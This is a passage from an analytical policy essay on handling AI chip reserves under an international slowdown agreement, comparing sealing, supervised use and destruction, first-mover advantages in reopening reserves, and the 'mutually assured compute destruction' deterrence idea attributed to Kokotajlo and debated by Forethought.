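The economic objection to destroying chips is that even old ones can do valuable civilian work, whereas a state that scraps surplus warheads gives up little that its economy could use. Sealing the chips lets the owner change its mind, but it is cheaper only at first. If the example reserve's chips, worth $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion, have a useful life of five years, the owner loses about $450 million to $580 million for each year they sit idle. By the end of the fifth year, it has lost as much as if it had destroyed them.

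Supervised use keeps most of that value. Scher and colleagues would let chips in monitored facilities continue running as long as training stayed within the limits. According to the summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, verification hardware for Plan A would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Companies that can still serve their customers have less reason to fight an agreement, and researchers can use some of the chips to make AI safer.

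*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats this last benefit as decisive. It gives a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh limits on computing, with no exception for safety research, a 50 per cent chance of leading to a "great future". It gives a well-executed Plan A 95 per cent and no slowdown 20 per cent. These are one person's guesses, and those limits are not the same as a sealed reserve, though sealed chips can't be used for safety research either.

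However, supervised chips are by far the quickest to misuse because they are already connected, cooled and staffed. Inspectors therefore have to know what each one is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think the proposed monitoring methods are technically sufficient when combined, largely because the parties could shut a facility down completely if doubts remained. They leave open whether measurements outside the chip can cover every case.

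The task also becomes harder as the number of running chips grows. To rule out the misuse of 10,000 chips, inspectors have to vouch for 99 per cent of all computing if a million chips are running, and 99.9 per cent if 10 million are. Each chip put into storage reduces the amount of computing they have to understand, which may be the best reason to seal some chips even in an agreement that lets most of them run.

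Sealing therefore suits a period when supervision isn't yet good enough and the parties aren't ready to destroy any chips. Forethought makes a similar point about pausing hardware first. A government can add chips later if they turn out to be safe, but will be reluctant to scrap ones it already has. By the same reasoning, the parties can seal chips first and later release or destroy them in equal lots. Forethought's warning still applies to destroying them, however, because an owner who has paid to guard a reserve for five years may find it no easier to give up than a working data centre.

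### Equal reserves and the first to reopen

Equal reserves may not make an agreement stable, because the side that leaves first gains time. This is true even though neither side can gain more chips than the other by leaving. How much that time is worth depends on how quickly the chips can be put back into use and how soon the other side notices.

Suppose two countries each have 72,000 H100s in 1,000 racks. One starts to reopen its reserve, and the other notices a day later and does the same. If both keep their racks in warehouses and install five a day, the first country reaches a total of 10²⁴ operations about 13 days after its first rack starts running. The second reaches that total a day later.

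If both countries left their racks in data centres, ready to be switched on at once, the first would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in its one-day lead and pass the limit before the second had started a single chip. Each government would know this in advance, and in a crisis it might reopen its reserve because it feared that the other was about to. Forethought describes the same temptation in Plan A, where a project that fears being crushed by a rival's sudden progress has a reason to move first.

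Slow installation doesn't help if detection takes even longer. Even if its chips were stored in a warehouse, the first country could use a two-week lead to finish its 10²⁴ operations before the second had installed a rack. The parties therefore need both alarms that report an opening the same day and chips that take weeks to bring back into use.

Countries with equal numbers of chips also differ in other ways. The one with more spare halls and trained crews will restart sooner, and the one with better algorithms will get more out of every operation. The country that starts with more chips has little reason to accept equality, since it would have to seal more chips than its rival or let the rival acquire more.

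### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A gives stored chips a different role, as what would remain after each side had destroyed the other's newer data centres. It calls the threat of this destruction "mutually assured compute destruction", and relies on it to prevent a race using the hardware that the world would keep building during the agreement.

Kokotajlo proposes doing this in two ways at once. The first is to design new American chips so that they stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips so that they need one from the United States. The second is to put the data centres where the rival can reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If China moved to seize the buildings in Mongolia, the Americans would wreck their own chips before leaving. He hopes this would be less likely to provoke a war than missiles aimed at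 a data centre outside Washington.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the cold storage as a smaller, less frightening amount of computing power, divided in proportion to what each side had before the deal. It also suggests adding specialised chips with a safer model permanently built into the hardware, so that they could run nothing else. The authors have good reason to prepare for failure, since they put the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent. If the risk were constant, that would be nearly 7 per cent a year.

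Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Detecting a secret burst of AI research might take days, by which time the cheat could have copied its models and discoveries to somewhere safe. Destroying the chips might take days more if the cheat had disabled the codes and flown in troops. Forethought is most concerned that the other side would decide not to act, because destroying the cheat's chips would mean losing its own. The fear of retaliation that keeps countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here keep them from carrying out the punishment. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both countries would also have to lose their chip factories and much of their robotic industry.

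The reserves make this worse for China, the weaker side, because the stored chips favour the United States by ten to one. Punishing an American violation would therefore increase the American lead.

Kokotajlo replies that the economic cost is supposed to be high. If it were low, governments would threaten each other's chips over tariffs. A major power that believed it was about to lose all its influence would still press the button. He accepts that a new American president might decide superintelligence was now safe to build, and that the United States would go ahead if other countries were worried but not enough to wreck their economies. He considers this better than the present situation because everyone would have had several more years to prepare. He also calls Forethought's alternative, a freeze on new data centres while algorithms slowly improve, a reasonable plan, but objects that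 nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

Forethought has the stronger argument about whether the threat is credible, and a larger reserve would only partly address it. The more chips a country has in storage, the less it loses by carrying out the threat. But it would also use those chips in the race that followed. A reserve small enough to keep that race slow would do little to reduce the loss.

Forethought also suggests that governments could program reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval when the systems detected a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but also any chance to correct a mistake. At the failure rate assumed earlier, one store with 1,000 seals could produce five false alarms a year, so no such system should act on evidence from a seal.

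By inference, inspecting cold storage of this kind would differ from inspecting an ordinary reserve in two ways. In Plan A, a cheating host would gain by storing too many chips as well as too few, because the stored chips decide who is ahead after everything else is gone. Inspectors would therefore have to look for missing chips and for extra ones, including entire undeclared stores.

Inspectors would also have to know where the chips are, and a government that receives their reports could use the location to attack the reserve. A reserve can be a fallback only if it survives the collapse of the agreement. To protect it, the owner could divide it among many sites or put it deep underground, but inspectors would then have more places to visit, and the chips would take longer to bring back into use.
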